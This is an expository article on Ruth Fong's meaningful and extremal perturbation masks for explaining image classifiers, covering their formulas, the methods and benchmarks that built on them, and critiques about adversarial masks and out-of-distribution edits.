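# Ruth Fong's perturbation masks: their influence on attribution methods and the criticisms they drew

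## How a learned mask explains a classifier's decision

Ruth Fong is a computer scientist who studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks that process images. According to her Princeton University staff page, she earned her doctorate at the University of Oxford in 2020 and joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021. Two of her methods explain the decisions of an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to a category such as "flute" or "golden retriever". They hide parts of the picture and measure how the classifier's score for that category changes. Fong developed both methods with her doctoral advisor, Andrea Vedaldi, and Mandela Patrick is joint first author of the paper on the second.

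Each method produces a mask that gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes its information. An optimiser adjusts these values until it finds a small region that strongly affects the classifier's score. Fong and Vedaldi published the first method, meaningful perturbations, in 2017. The second, extremal perturbations, came out in 2019 and fixed what its inventors had come to see as a flaw in the first. Other researchers have extended the masks, and some have questioned whether the masks show evidence that the classifier uses.

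### Attribution and the trouble with gradients

In her Oxford thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) treats both methods as approaches to attribution, the problem of finding which parts of an input are responsible for a model's output. The result is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, an image that shows how much importance the method assigns to each pixel. The simplest heatmap comes from the gradient of the class score, which measures how fast the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. It requires little computation, just one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

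Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a linear classifier to show what is wrong with it. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b

If f is a linear classifier with weights w, its gradient with respect to the image x is w. The gradient therefore depends only on the classifier and is the same for a photograph of a robin as for one of an empty sky. Suppose an image has two pixels, with weights 3 and 1 and values 0 and 5. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher, although that pixel adds nothing to the score and the second adds 5.

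A gradient measures the effect of arbitrary small changes, and for a linear classifier that effect is the same for every input image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on what the change to the input means, and that deletion is the natural change for attribution. Multiplying the image by a mask and differentiating with respect to the mask, starting from all ones, gives w times x at each pixel for the linear classifier. In the two-pixel case, this produces the correct values, 0 and 5. In a deep network the plain gradient varies with the image, so the problem is milder. Fong and Vedaldi still think it can explain why gradient heatmaps look diffuse, often responding strongly where the image shows nothing obviously relevant.

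Fong's thesis describes a further weakness, saturation. A trained network is often at least 90% confident, and at that point a slight change to any one pixel barely affects the score, even when removing the whole object would greatly reduce the score.

### Meaningful perturbations

In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested a classifier by sliding a grey square across an image and recording the class score at each position. A square of one size tests only one kind of deletion. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method instead learns the shape of the hidden region.

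Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. They can therefore measure an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the model does, by its prediction error. A mask fits this definition because it can be tested as a prediction that the classifier's score will drop sharply when the region it marks is hidden.

Deletion needs a definition too, because a digital image has no "nothing" to put in place of a pixel. Fong and Vedaldi try three fill-ins. Writing m ⊗ x for the image x edited by the mask m, the value at pixel u is one of the following:

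- constant: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ, where μ is an average colour
- noise: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u), where η(u) is a random value drawn afresh for each pixel
- blur: the image smoothed around u by a Gaussian kernel of width σ·(1 − m(u)), with a maximum width σ of 10 pixels

The blur formula printed in 2017 has m(u) where it should have 1 − m(u). As printed, it would blur most where the mask is 1, which reverses the convention of the other two formulas. The 2019 paper prints it correctly, but the introduction to Fong's thesis again uses 1 for a fully perturbed pixel, so readers need to check which convention each text uses.

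With a fill-in chosen, the search can take either of two forms. In the deletion game, the optimiser looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score f:

minimise λ·Σ(1 − m(u)) + f(m ⊗ x)

The sum counts the deleted pixels, and the number λ sets the price of each. In the preservation game, it looks for the smallest region whose retention keeps the score:

minimise λ·Σ m(u) − f(m ⊗ x)

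The smallest region that preserves a classifier's score can differ from the smallest region whose deletion lowers it. In a picture of three dogs, keeping one dog may be enough to preserve the "dog" score, while all three must be deleted before the score falls.

Neither formula works well as it stands. Fong and Vedaldi found that the optimiser drifts towards finely structured masks that fool the network instead of hiding evidence. They added two safeguards. The first is jitter: the optimiser shifts the image and mask against each other by a few pixels at random, so that a mask which works only in one exact position gains nothing. The second is a penalty on total variation, a cost on abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The full deletion objective is then:

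minimise λ₁·Σ(1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ|∇m(u)|^β + the average of f(m ⊗ x) over random shifts

Here ∇m(u) is the local slope of the mask, and the exponent β makes the penalty disproportionately larger for steep slopes. The optimiser also learns a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values instead of setting each pixel separately. It enlarges the grid eightfold and blurs the result, which rules out fine detail from the start.

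In the standard set-up, the score is the probability that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigns to the target class. The search starts from the smallest centred circle that, when blurred, lowers the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would. It then takes 300 gradient steps, with λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. The method computes the network's gradients on a series of edited images, whereas the older heatmap used a single gradient computed on the original. In one example, the learned mask blurs part of a picture of a flute, and the probability of "flute" drops from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

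#### What the masks turned up

The best-known use of such a mask is catching a classifier that has learned the wrong association. In an example from Fong and Vedaldi, the mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred each object by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the classifier's score more than blurring the jar. They suggest that pictures of chocolate sauce in ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train the classifier, contain more spoons than jars. That appeared to be true of the images they looked through, though they give no count. The blurring test is good evidence that the spoon mattered to this decision, but their explanation of why it mattered is a plausible guess.

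The same check settled a disagreement between two methods over an image of a truck. Contrastive excitation backprop, a rival method that sends a class-specific signal backwards through the network, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box placed according to the learned mask lowered it sharply.

Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to test a hunch that eyes matter more than feet when a classifier identifies an animal. They took 3,558 ImageNet pictures from 76 animal classes, with the positions of eyes and feet already marked, and averaged the mask values around each mark. In all 76 classes the values were lower at the eyes, which means that the optimiser removed eyes more readily than feet. The average at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

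Fong and Vedaldi compared their masks with other attribution methods by drawing the tightest box around each method's highlighted region, blurring the box, and measuring how large it had to be to suppress the classifier's score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at every level. This is a fair test of whether the optimiser works, but a weak test of whether the masks are better than other methods, because only the masks had been optimised to lower the score by blurring a small area.

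### Why one sum cannot weigh score, area and smoothness

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) criticize their own formula from two years earlier. They object that it adds up a class score, a mask area and a measure of smoothness, which "are not commensurate", so there is no common unit for weighing pixels against score. Changing the weights produces a different mask, with no clear way to tell which mask is the better explanation.

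To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that the best masks keeping 5%, 10% and 20% of an image score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The table gives the score minus λ times the area for three values of λ.

| Area kept | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.50 | **0.35** |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.60** | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.50 | −0.10 |

For the same network and picture, changing the penalty on mask area changes which mask is selected. The largest is selected at λ = 0.5, the middle one at λ = 2 and the smallest at λ = 5. The 'right' λ also depends on the scale of the score. If the scores are multiplied by ten, λ = 5 selects the 20% mask. Choosing the smallest mask that scores at least 0.80, instead of using the sum, removes the need for λ and selects the 10% mask. The 0.80 threshold is still a choice, but its meaning is easy to state.

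Fong and Vedaldi themselves used an area weight ten times their default and a different β when they tested how well masks locate objects. In *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show some 2017 masks that miss the object entirely or look speckled, which they attribute "most likely in part" to the trade-off between the penalties. They also note that the old masks form a single connected blob even when a picture contains several objects of the same class. Their side-by-side comparison is not fully controlled, because the old masks explain GoogLeNet and the new ones explain VGG16, a different network.

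### Extremal perturbations

The 2019 method fixes the area in advance. For a chosen fraction a of the image, it searches a set of smooth masks for the one with the largest effect:

mₐ = the smooth mask of area a that maximises f(m ⊗ x)

This is the preservation game without the area term in its objective. A deletion version minimises the score of what lies outside the mask, and a hybrid maximises the score of what lies inside minus the score of what lies outside. Blur again usually replaces the hidden regions. The score is now the network's raw output for the class, before it is converted to a probability.

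Holding the area fixed is harder than it sounds. One could require the mask values to add up to the right total, but a uniform grey mask would pass. Fong and colleagues instead sort all the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with a target list, which has zeros for the fraction 1 − a and ones for the fraction a. The penalty is the squared distance between the lists:

R = ‖sorted(m) − target‖²

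For example, a ten-pixel mask with a target area of 20% has a target list of eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has the correct total, but its penalty is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. A mask with two pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has no penalty, wherever those two pixels lie. So the penalty sets the area and pushes the values towards 0 or 1, while the score determines the position. Gradient methods still work with sorting because the optimiser computes the gradient for each sorted value and sends it back to the pixel the value came from.

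The penalty does enter the objective with a weight λ, but Fong and colleagues reply that this λ has a different role. They make it as large as is numerically possible, so that the mask must very nearly meet the target and the exact size of λ should hardly affect the result. This argument is mostly persuasive, but a smooth mask has to pass through intermediate values at its edge, and those values always incur a penalty. The supplement describes this side effect as desirable because it shortens the boundary and favours compact masks. It also reintroduces a mild preference about shape, scaled by λ, into the objective.

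Smoothness itself comes from the way the method builds a mask. The optimiser adjusts a coarse grid of values, and each value spreads to its neighbours through a bump-shaped kernel. Ordinary smoothing would average the contributions, which dampens them: a lone 1 between zeros, smoothed with the profile 0.5, 1, 0.5, becomes 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Max-convolution takes the largest contribution at each point instead:

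m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

where m̄ is the grid and k the kernel. The lone 1 now becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5. Fong and colleagues prove that wherever the grid value is 1 the final mask is 1 too, provided the kernel peaks at 1, and that the mask never changes more steeply than the kernel. A strict maximum passes a gradient to only one contributor at a time, so in practice they use a softened maximum, a weighted average that leans heavily towards the largest values. The proof covers the strict version, while the software runs the soft one, under which a grid value of 1 can come out below 1. With either version the mask still passes through intermediate values at its edges, so it is nearly binary and not exactly so.

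In the last step, the method computes the best mask for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, starting afresh each time. It then reports the smallest area whose mask reaches a threshold score, which in the experiments is the score of the unaltered image. The mask at that smallest area is the extremal perturbation. Viewed from smallest to largest, the masks also rank the parts of an object. The 5% masks keep a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and the 20% masks keep much more of the object.

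#### Does no smaller mask do as well?

Fong and colleagues conclude from the sweep that any mask smaller than the extremal one must fall short of the threshold, so a single picture would sum up a family of experiments. This is correct as a definition, but it describes the mask the software returns only under certain conditions.

The comparison covers only smooth masks. A smaller mask with jagged or speckled edges might well reach the threshold, and the 2017 work had already found masks of that sort that change the output through their own structure. The conclusion also assumes that the optimiser finds the best mask at each area, but it takes gradient steps from a single starting point and is not guaranteed to find it. A failure at 10% therefore shows only that this search found no adequate mask. The smallest area that passes is also only the smallest of the six on the grid, so an image that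 fails at 10% and passes at 20% might have passed at 11%.

#### Has the method lost its tunable settings?

According to the 2019 abstract, the new method makes it possible to "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem", meaning the settings that a person picks before the search begins. The method does remove the trade-off between score and area, the setting that did the most to make the meaning of the 2017 masks unclear. But someone still has to choose the fill-in and its strength, the width of the kernel, the spacing of the grid, the number of steps, the schedule for λ, the list of areas and the threshold.

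Implementing the method still involves many choices. Facebook's released *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* sets a maximum blur width of 20 pixels, twice that of 2017, a kernel size of 21 and a grid step of 7. It runs 800 steps by default, compared with 1,600 in the paper. The paper doubles λ twice, a fourfold rise, while the code raises it by 0.35% at every step, or about sixteenfold over a default run. The code also mirrors the edited image left to right on every second step. None of these choices is unreasonable, and some may make little difference, but two people who report "the extremal perturbation" of an image can get different masks. The blur strength in particular helps define what removing a pixel means.

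### How the score grows with the area

Each area has its own best mask, so plotting the score against the area shows how evidence accumulates. In Fong and colleagues' example, a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image already gives a higher "porcupine" score than the complete picture. When they blur the selected region and keep everything else, blurring about 20% of the image is enough to lower the score to roughly that of a fully blurred image.

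So a small part of the picture is sufficient for the classification, and a slightly larger part is necessary for it. The overshoot is the odder result. Fong (2020), in the tutorial slides *Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, comments that "suppressing the background may overdrive the network". The background may have counted as evidence against "porcupine", or a sharp animal on a blurred background may be an unusual input that the network reacts to strongly. The curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

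Fong and colleagues also expected that showing the network more of the best evidence would never lower the score. They tested this on the ImageNet validation set and found that for 98.45% of the images, every larger mask scored at least as high as every smaller one. They concluded that networks mostly integrate evidence monotonically.

The figure is less impressive than it looks because the test covers only areas below the smallest sufficient one. The porcupine curve must fall somewhere beyond 15%, since at 100% it must equal the score of the complete picture, but the test excludes that range by design. On the standard grid, an image whose smallest sufficient area is 5% or 10% passes automatically, because there are no two smaller masks to compare. This applies to about a third of the example images in the supplement. If the smallest sufficient area is 20%, there is only one pair to compare,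 5% and 10%. The result does support the modest claim that the score seldom drops as a small region grows towards the smallest sufficient area.

### From pixels to channels

The sorted-area penalty also works on masks that aren't images, and Fong and colleagues apply it inside the network as well. A layer of a classifier has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern and records where in the image it occurs. They take a middle layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels and learn a mask with one value per channel, where 0 turns the channel off everywhere in the image. They then use the sweep to find the fewest channels that keep the class score at its original level. In the examples they show, that number ranges from one to a hundred.

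A list of channel numbers is hard for a person to interpret, so Fong and her colleagues turn it into images. They use an optimiser to generate one image that would activate the layer in the same way as the original picture, and a second that matches only the channels the mask kept. The differences between the two images suggest which visual features those channels carry. They also average the channel masks over all the validation images of a class to find the most important channel for that class. In the two cases they show, this channel looks highly specific to the class, but they judge this by eye and do not measure it. In her thesis, Fong concedes that making channel masks interpretable was one of the difficulties of the work. She suggests trying values other than zero for a silenced channel, which raises the same question as choosing what should replace the masked parts of an image.

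## Later methods and benchmarks that built on the masks

Fong's thesis lists several later methods as extensions of the 2017 masks, but their developers describe the connection differently. One team adopted the learned mask and the area penalty. Another used the blur but learned no mask, and a third had worked in parallel and used the 2017 masks as a baseline. The masks also influenced how researchers score heatmaps.

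### Predicting a mask in one pass

Fong's 2017 method needs 300 gradient steps for every image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network that produces a mask in a single forward pass and handles more than a hundred images a second on a standard graphics processor.

Dabkowski and Gal call the target of the preservation game the smallest sufficient region and that of the deletion game the smallest destroying region. They want a single mask that does well on both counts, so they train the network to minimise

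λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·average(m) − log f(inside) + λ₃·f(outside)^λ₄

Here TV is the total variation of the mask, and f(inside) and f(outside) are the class probabilities when the classifier is given only what lies inside or outside the mask. The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, so reducing f(outside) still lowers the loss noticeably when f(outside) is already small. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the probability by only 0.009, but changes f(outside)^0.3 from about 0.25 to 0.13.

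During training, Dabkowski and Gal's masking network at first ignored the class it was supposed to explain and masked the most prominent object. They corrected this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and penalising any mask in those cases. The risk with predicted masks is that a network can learn where objects usually are instead of what the classifier relies on. In her thesis, Fong raises the related objection that a trained masking network is limited on images outside its training domain. Dabkowski and Gal concede that their network may have its own biases, but argue that optimising a mask for one image overfits it to that image.

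When Dabkowski and Gal used their masking network to explain GoogLeNet's classifications, boxes drawn around the predicted masks missed the object in 36.9% of ImageNet images, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. The comparison is inconclusive because the masking network contains a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, which may account for some of its ability to locate objects. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masking network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and judged by eye that its masks were easy to interpret.

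Fong's thesis and a 2019 paper by Fong and colleagues describe Dabkowski and Gal's method as building on meaningful perturbations. Dabkowski and Gal describe meaningful perturbations as parallel work that suggested similar concepts, and their account is better evidence of how their method came about. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) puts both methods into one general formula. It trains a masking network, as Dabkowski and Gal did, but does not give the network the correct label, because people often want an explanation when they don't know the right answer.

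### Blurring an Atari agent's view

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explain programs that have learned to play video games. They take their introductory example, a robin classifier, from Fong and Vedaldi. They also credit them, along with Dabkowski and Gal, with blending an image into a second one that adds as little new information as possible. However, they don't learn a mask. They blur a small soft-edged spot in the current frame, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this at intervals of five pixels. The importance of a spot is

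½·‖π(original) − π(blurred)‖²

where π is the list of raw scores that the agent gives to its possible actions. Fong's thesis calls this an extension of meaningful perturbations, but the procedure is closer to Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, with blur in place of grey. Because it tests one spot at a time, it can miss two regions that matter only in combination.

The heatmaps still changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood their agents. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The heatmaps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's decisions depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits a predictable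 opponent. But the agent has a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent could also have been tracking the ball from earlier frames.

### Masks for time series

Dynamask, the method that builds most directly on the masks, explains predictions made from several measurements recorded over time. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) say that they use the mask concept from both Fong papers. Their mask has one value for each measurement at each time step. They adopt the sorted-area penalty from 2019, for the same reason as its inventors, and keep the idea of an extremal mask.

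They replace the score and the fill-in. Fong's preservation game looks for a high class score, whereas Dynamask looks for a prediction close to the original one, which also works for models that predict a quantity. Instead of blurring across neighbouring pixels, it can use the average of the same measurement at nearby times:

m·x + (1 − m)·(average of x over a window around that time)

Suppose a patient's blood pressure reads 80, 80, 140, 80, 80. With a window of one step on either side, fully masking the spike replaces 140 with 100, the average of 80, 140 and 80. A mask value of 0.5 would give 120. Averaging suits a model that reacts to sudden changes, but it cannot remove a steady signal. If every reading were 140, the average would also be 140, and the mask would have no effect even if the high pressure were the reason for the prediction.

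*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) also describes Fong and Vedaldi's two games and presents Dynamask as their adaptation to time series. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses Dynamask to identify which clinical measurements matter to a model that predicts drug-resistant infections, and at which times.

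### XRAI, an independent relative

XRAI, published in the same year as extremal perturbations, also produces regions of increasing area. In a picture of two goldfinches, it selects one bird when limited to 3% of the image and both at 10%. Fong's thesis treats it as an independent, perturbation-based technique. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) instead places it in the other main family, methods that send a signal backwards through the network. It builds on integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients computed at steps between a blank image and the actual one.

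XRAI works in three steps:

1. It divides the image into segments six times, at different scales, so that the segments overlap.
2. It computes integrated gradients from a black and a white starting image, because a black one alone gives no importance to black pixels.
3. It repeatedly adds the segment with the most importance per unit of area, until it has covered the image or run out of segments.

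XRAI builds its regions by adding segments greedily, so each larger region contains the smaller ones. Extremal perturbations are optimised separately for each area, so the 20% mask need not contain the 5% mask. In her thesis, Fong prefers extremal perturbations because they allow a search over many smooth, free-form shapes, while XRAI is limited to combinations of ready-made segments. She is right that the search is more flexible, but she offers no experiment to show that the resulting explanations are more faithful.

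Fong also suggests that XRAI uses segments to avoid adversarial masks, which change the output through their own shape. But Kapishnikov and colleagues say they used segments because they found that integrated gradients can assign zero importance to a pixel that strongly affects the output, while sums over larger regions are more reliable. In any case, XRAI is much less likely to produce an adversarial mask because it doesn't optimise its regions against the classifier's output.

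### A common framework for methods that remove features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including both of Fong's, differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the results. The table lists these choices for the mask methods and, for comparison, Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion. All four methods explain an individual prediction.

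| Method | How it removes features | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | the effect of removing each part |
| Meaningful perturbations | blurs them | a small set whose removal gives a low score |
| Extremal perturbations | blurs them | a set of fixed size that gives a high score |
| Dabkowski and Gal | replaces them with default values | a split between a high-scoring and a low-scoring set |

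In this framework the two Fong methods differ only in how they summarise. The difference is smaller still in practice, because each paper also describes the opposite game. Covert and colleagues write Dabkowski and Gal's objective, without its smoothness terms, as

maximise u(S) − γ·u(rest) − λ·|S|

where u(S) is the score when the model sees only the features in the set S, and |S| is the number of features. Setting γ to zero gives Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, and dropping u(S) instead gives their deletion game.

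The framework also explains why the masks take values between 0 and 1. An exact search would have to test every possible set of features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 cells from a grid of 100. A continuous mask can be optimized with gradient steps instead.

Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because the blurred image still depends on the original pixels. A large, smooth object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring, so a blur-based mask can understate the object's importance when it contains the evidence for the class.

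### The deletion and insertion metrics

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores for heatmaps and cites Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper as the motivation for them. The idea of deleting regions in order of importance is older, and Fong's thesis traces one version to a 2015 paper by Sebastian Bach and colleagues. The RISE attribution method hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives more importance to pixels that were visible when the class score was high. It doesn't learn a mask or need gradients.

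The deletion metric sets pixels to zero, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the class probability after each step. The insertion metric starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
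|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.21** |
| Deletion, heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Insertion, heatmap A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.66** |
| Insertion, heatmap B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.00/2), or about 0.21. Heatmap A scores better on both metrics because it ranks the most influential quarter first.

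Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because a sharp region on a plain background can itself look like an object. The classifier might label an oval patch a balloon, for example. On ImageNet with the ResNet50 classifier, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 against 0.123, where lower is better) and insertion (0.726 against 0.677). Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer with gradients. The comparison did not include Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which inspired the metrics.

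### The pointing game and TorchRay

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of a heatmap lies on the named object. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi tested their masks on about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with marked objects. The masks scored 37.5%, against 51.0% for the best method, contrastive excitation backprop, and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre. Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected to do well, because the deletion game is designed to find the smallest influential part or a misleading association, and neither has to lie on the object. They also noticed that the masks often failed on very small objects, and blamed this on the penalties for area and roughness.

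A simpler test in the same experiment, sliding a soft-edged blurred circle of fixed size across the image, scored 45.4%, well above the learned mask. Fong and Vedaldi took this as support for using blur to delete evidence. It also suggests that the optimisation hurt object localisation more than it helped.

For the 2019 paper, Fong and her colleagues, including Vedaldi, built *TorchRay*, a software package for the PyTorch machine-learning library. It contains attribution methods from several research groups and code to reproduce published results. Fong wrote in her thesis that the field had been held back because other people's methods and metrics were hard to reproduce, and that similar packages could generate heatmaps but were generally not designed for benchmarking. Fong and her colleagues used TorchRay to run the pointing game on two networks and two datasets, COCO and the smaller PASCAL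 VOC. The table gives the percentage of hits for selected methods.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | **90.7** | 49.7 | **58.5** |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | **54.2** | 57.3 |
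| Extremal perturbations | **88.0** | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations scored highest in one of the four pairings, VOC with VGG16, where they beat RISE by 1.1 points. Fong and colleagues call the method competitive, which is fair, but differences between implementations can be larger than that lead. RISE's score on VOC with ResNet50 was 88.9 as reported by Petsiuk and colleagues, but 86.4 in TorchRay.

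The results also depend on extra processing. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added the masks for four areas and blurred the sum. They used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller, which builds some knowledge of the dataset into the score. The improvement from 37.5% in 2017 to more than 50% in 2019 is also hard to interpret, because the earlier test used a different network, GoogLeNet, and a subset of the images.

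### Fong's objections to the benchmarks

Fong argues in her thesis that the pointing game can penalise a faithful explanation. If a classifier has learned to recognise dumbbells by the arms that usually hold them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the arm and count as a miss. A heatmap that highlighted the dumbbell would count as a hit despite misrepresenting the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues had made the same objection with the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road. The objection weakens the main numerical comparison in Fong's 2019 paper, because the pointing game measures how well extremal perturbations find objects, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on those objects.

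Fong regards deletion as a better test because it measures the effect on the model itself, but she sees two biases in it. The first favours heatmaps made of scattered pixels. Scattered pixels spread across more of an object than the same number in a compact patch, and deleting them leaves unnatural-looking holes that can confuse the classifier. This puts smooth masks like Fong's at a disadvantage. She credits Kapishnikov and colleagues with pointing out this problem. In their version of the test, they gradually sharpen a blurred image and use the compressed file size, instead of the number of pixels, to measure how much information has been revealed.

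The second bias favours methods that work the same way as the metric, and Fong gives XRAI's greedy selection of regions as an example. The concern also applies to her masks, as it did in the 2017 test with blurred boxes, but they gain less from a test that fills the gaps with black instead of blur.

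## Adversarial masks and inputs unlike the training data

Some of the earliest evidence against learned masks comes from the paper that introduced them. Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that made GoogLeNet misclassify an image without simply deleting the evidence for the correct class. One had intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. The other left a pole in place and had sharp marks in the sky.

Edited images raise two objections. They may be out-of-distribution, or unlike the model's training data, so the class score may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. The mask may also be adversarial, meaning its own shape or edges change the output. Fong and Vedaldi treat these as a single problem, which they call artifacts and describe as images that a network has a negligible chance of receiving in normal use.

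Either problem can occur without the other. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite an example without any mask, in which a classifier of handwritten digits can be 91% confident about an image of random noise. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 whose training images had often contained grey patches, so grey areas were not unlike its training data. When they greyed out an object exactly along its outline, the shape of the grey area still seemed to help the network recognise classes such as sunglasses.

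### The purpose of each safeguard

Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur because a constant colour or random noise can create sharp contrasts, which trigger artifacts more easily. They use jitter, the random shifting of the image against the mask, because they see an explanation as a prediction that should also hold for slightly different edits. The smoothness penalty and the coarse grid keep the mask simple, which makes it less able to adapt to the network's quirks.

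The penalty isn't enough by itself to prevent these artifacts. The marks in the sky appeared with the default weights for area and smoothness, but with a constant colour as the fill-in. The swirls on the cup appeared when both weights were a tenth of the default and the optimiser used all three fill-ins together.

To check that their finished masks didn't depend on fine detail, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further and converted them to all-or-nothing masks at 20 thresholds. They used these simplified masks to hide parts of 5,000 ImageNet pictures with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class score dropped quickly with all three as the hidden region grew, although the optimiser had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks don't rely on a pattern peculiar to blur. The outline of the hidden region could still have contributed to the drop, because it was the same in all three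 cases. Moving the region to another part of the picture would have tested this, but they report no such control.

An explanation should sometimes reveal an artifact. Fong and Vedaldi also made masks for adversarial examples, which are pictures with faint added noise that causes a misclassification. These masks looked abnormal, and a classifier given only the masks could tell tampered pictures from clean ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to the tampered pictures restored the network's original answer in 40.64% of 5,000 cases, though blur may remove some of the noise wherever it is applied. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts reveal something about a network, but they suppress them because they want to describe how it behaves under normal conditions.

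A penalty on jagged masks does not rule them out, because the optimisation will still produce one if it changes the score enough to outweigh the penalty. In 2019, Fong and colleagues imposed a stricter limit by searching only among masks that change no more steeply than a fixed kernel allows, regardless of how much a steeper mask would improve the score. This limits how sharp the mask's edges can be, but the optimisation still determines its outline.

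### Counting false edges

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) measured artifacts in these smooth masks. Its hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear only after masking, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original picture. If a picture has 1,000 edge pixels and masking adds 200, the score is 0.2.

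On 500 random ImageNet pictures, smooth masks covering 20% of the image scored very close to zero. Masks without a smoothness constraint scored extremely high, and one created the outline of a barn absent from the original picture. Smaller masks and other classifiers gave consistent results. This confirms that the 2019 method removes the kind of artifact seen in the sky example. But smooth masks can hardly fail this test because it counts sharp edges, and a soft-edged blob whose shape influenced the classifier would also pass.

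Smooth masks also can't separate fine detail from whatever lies next to it. In a picture of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask keeps parts of both. Kolek and colleagues propose an alternative, ShearletX, which breaks the image into shearlets, small wave patterns with different positions, sizes and orientations, and learns how much of each to keep. They prove that this cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. In their tests, ShearletX added slightly more false edges than the smooth masks, but kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it retained. It is about five times slower.

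### Masks that support the wrong label

Researchers often test a mask by checking whether the pixels it keeps are enough for the network to give the same answer. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that passing this test doesn't prove those pixels caused the answer, because the positions of the hidden pixels can also carry a signal.

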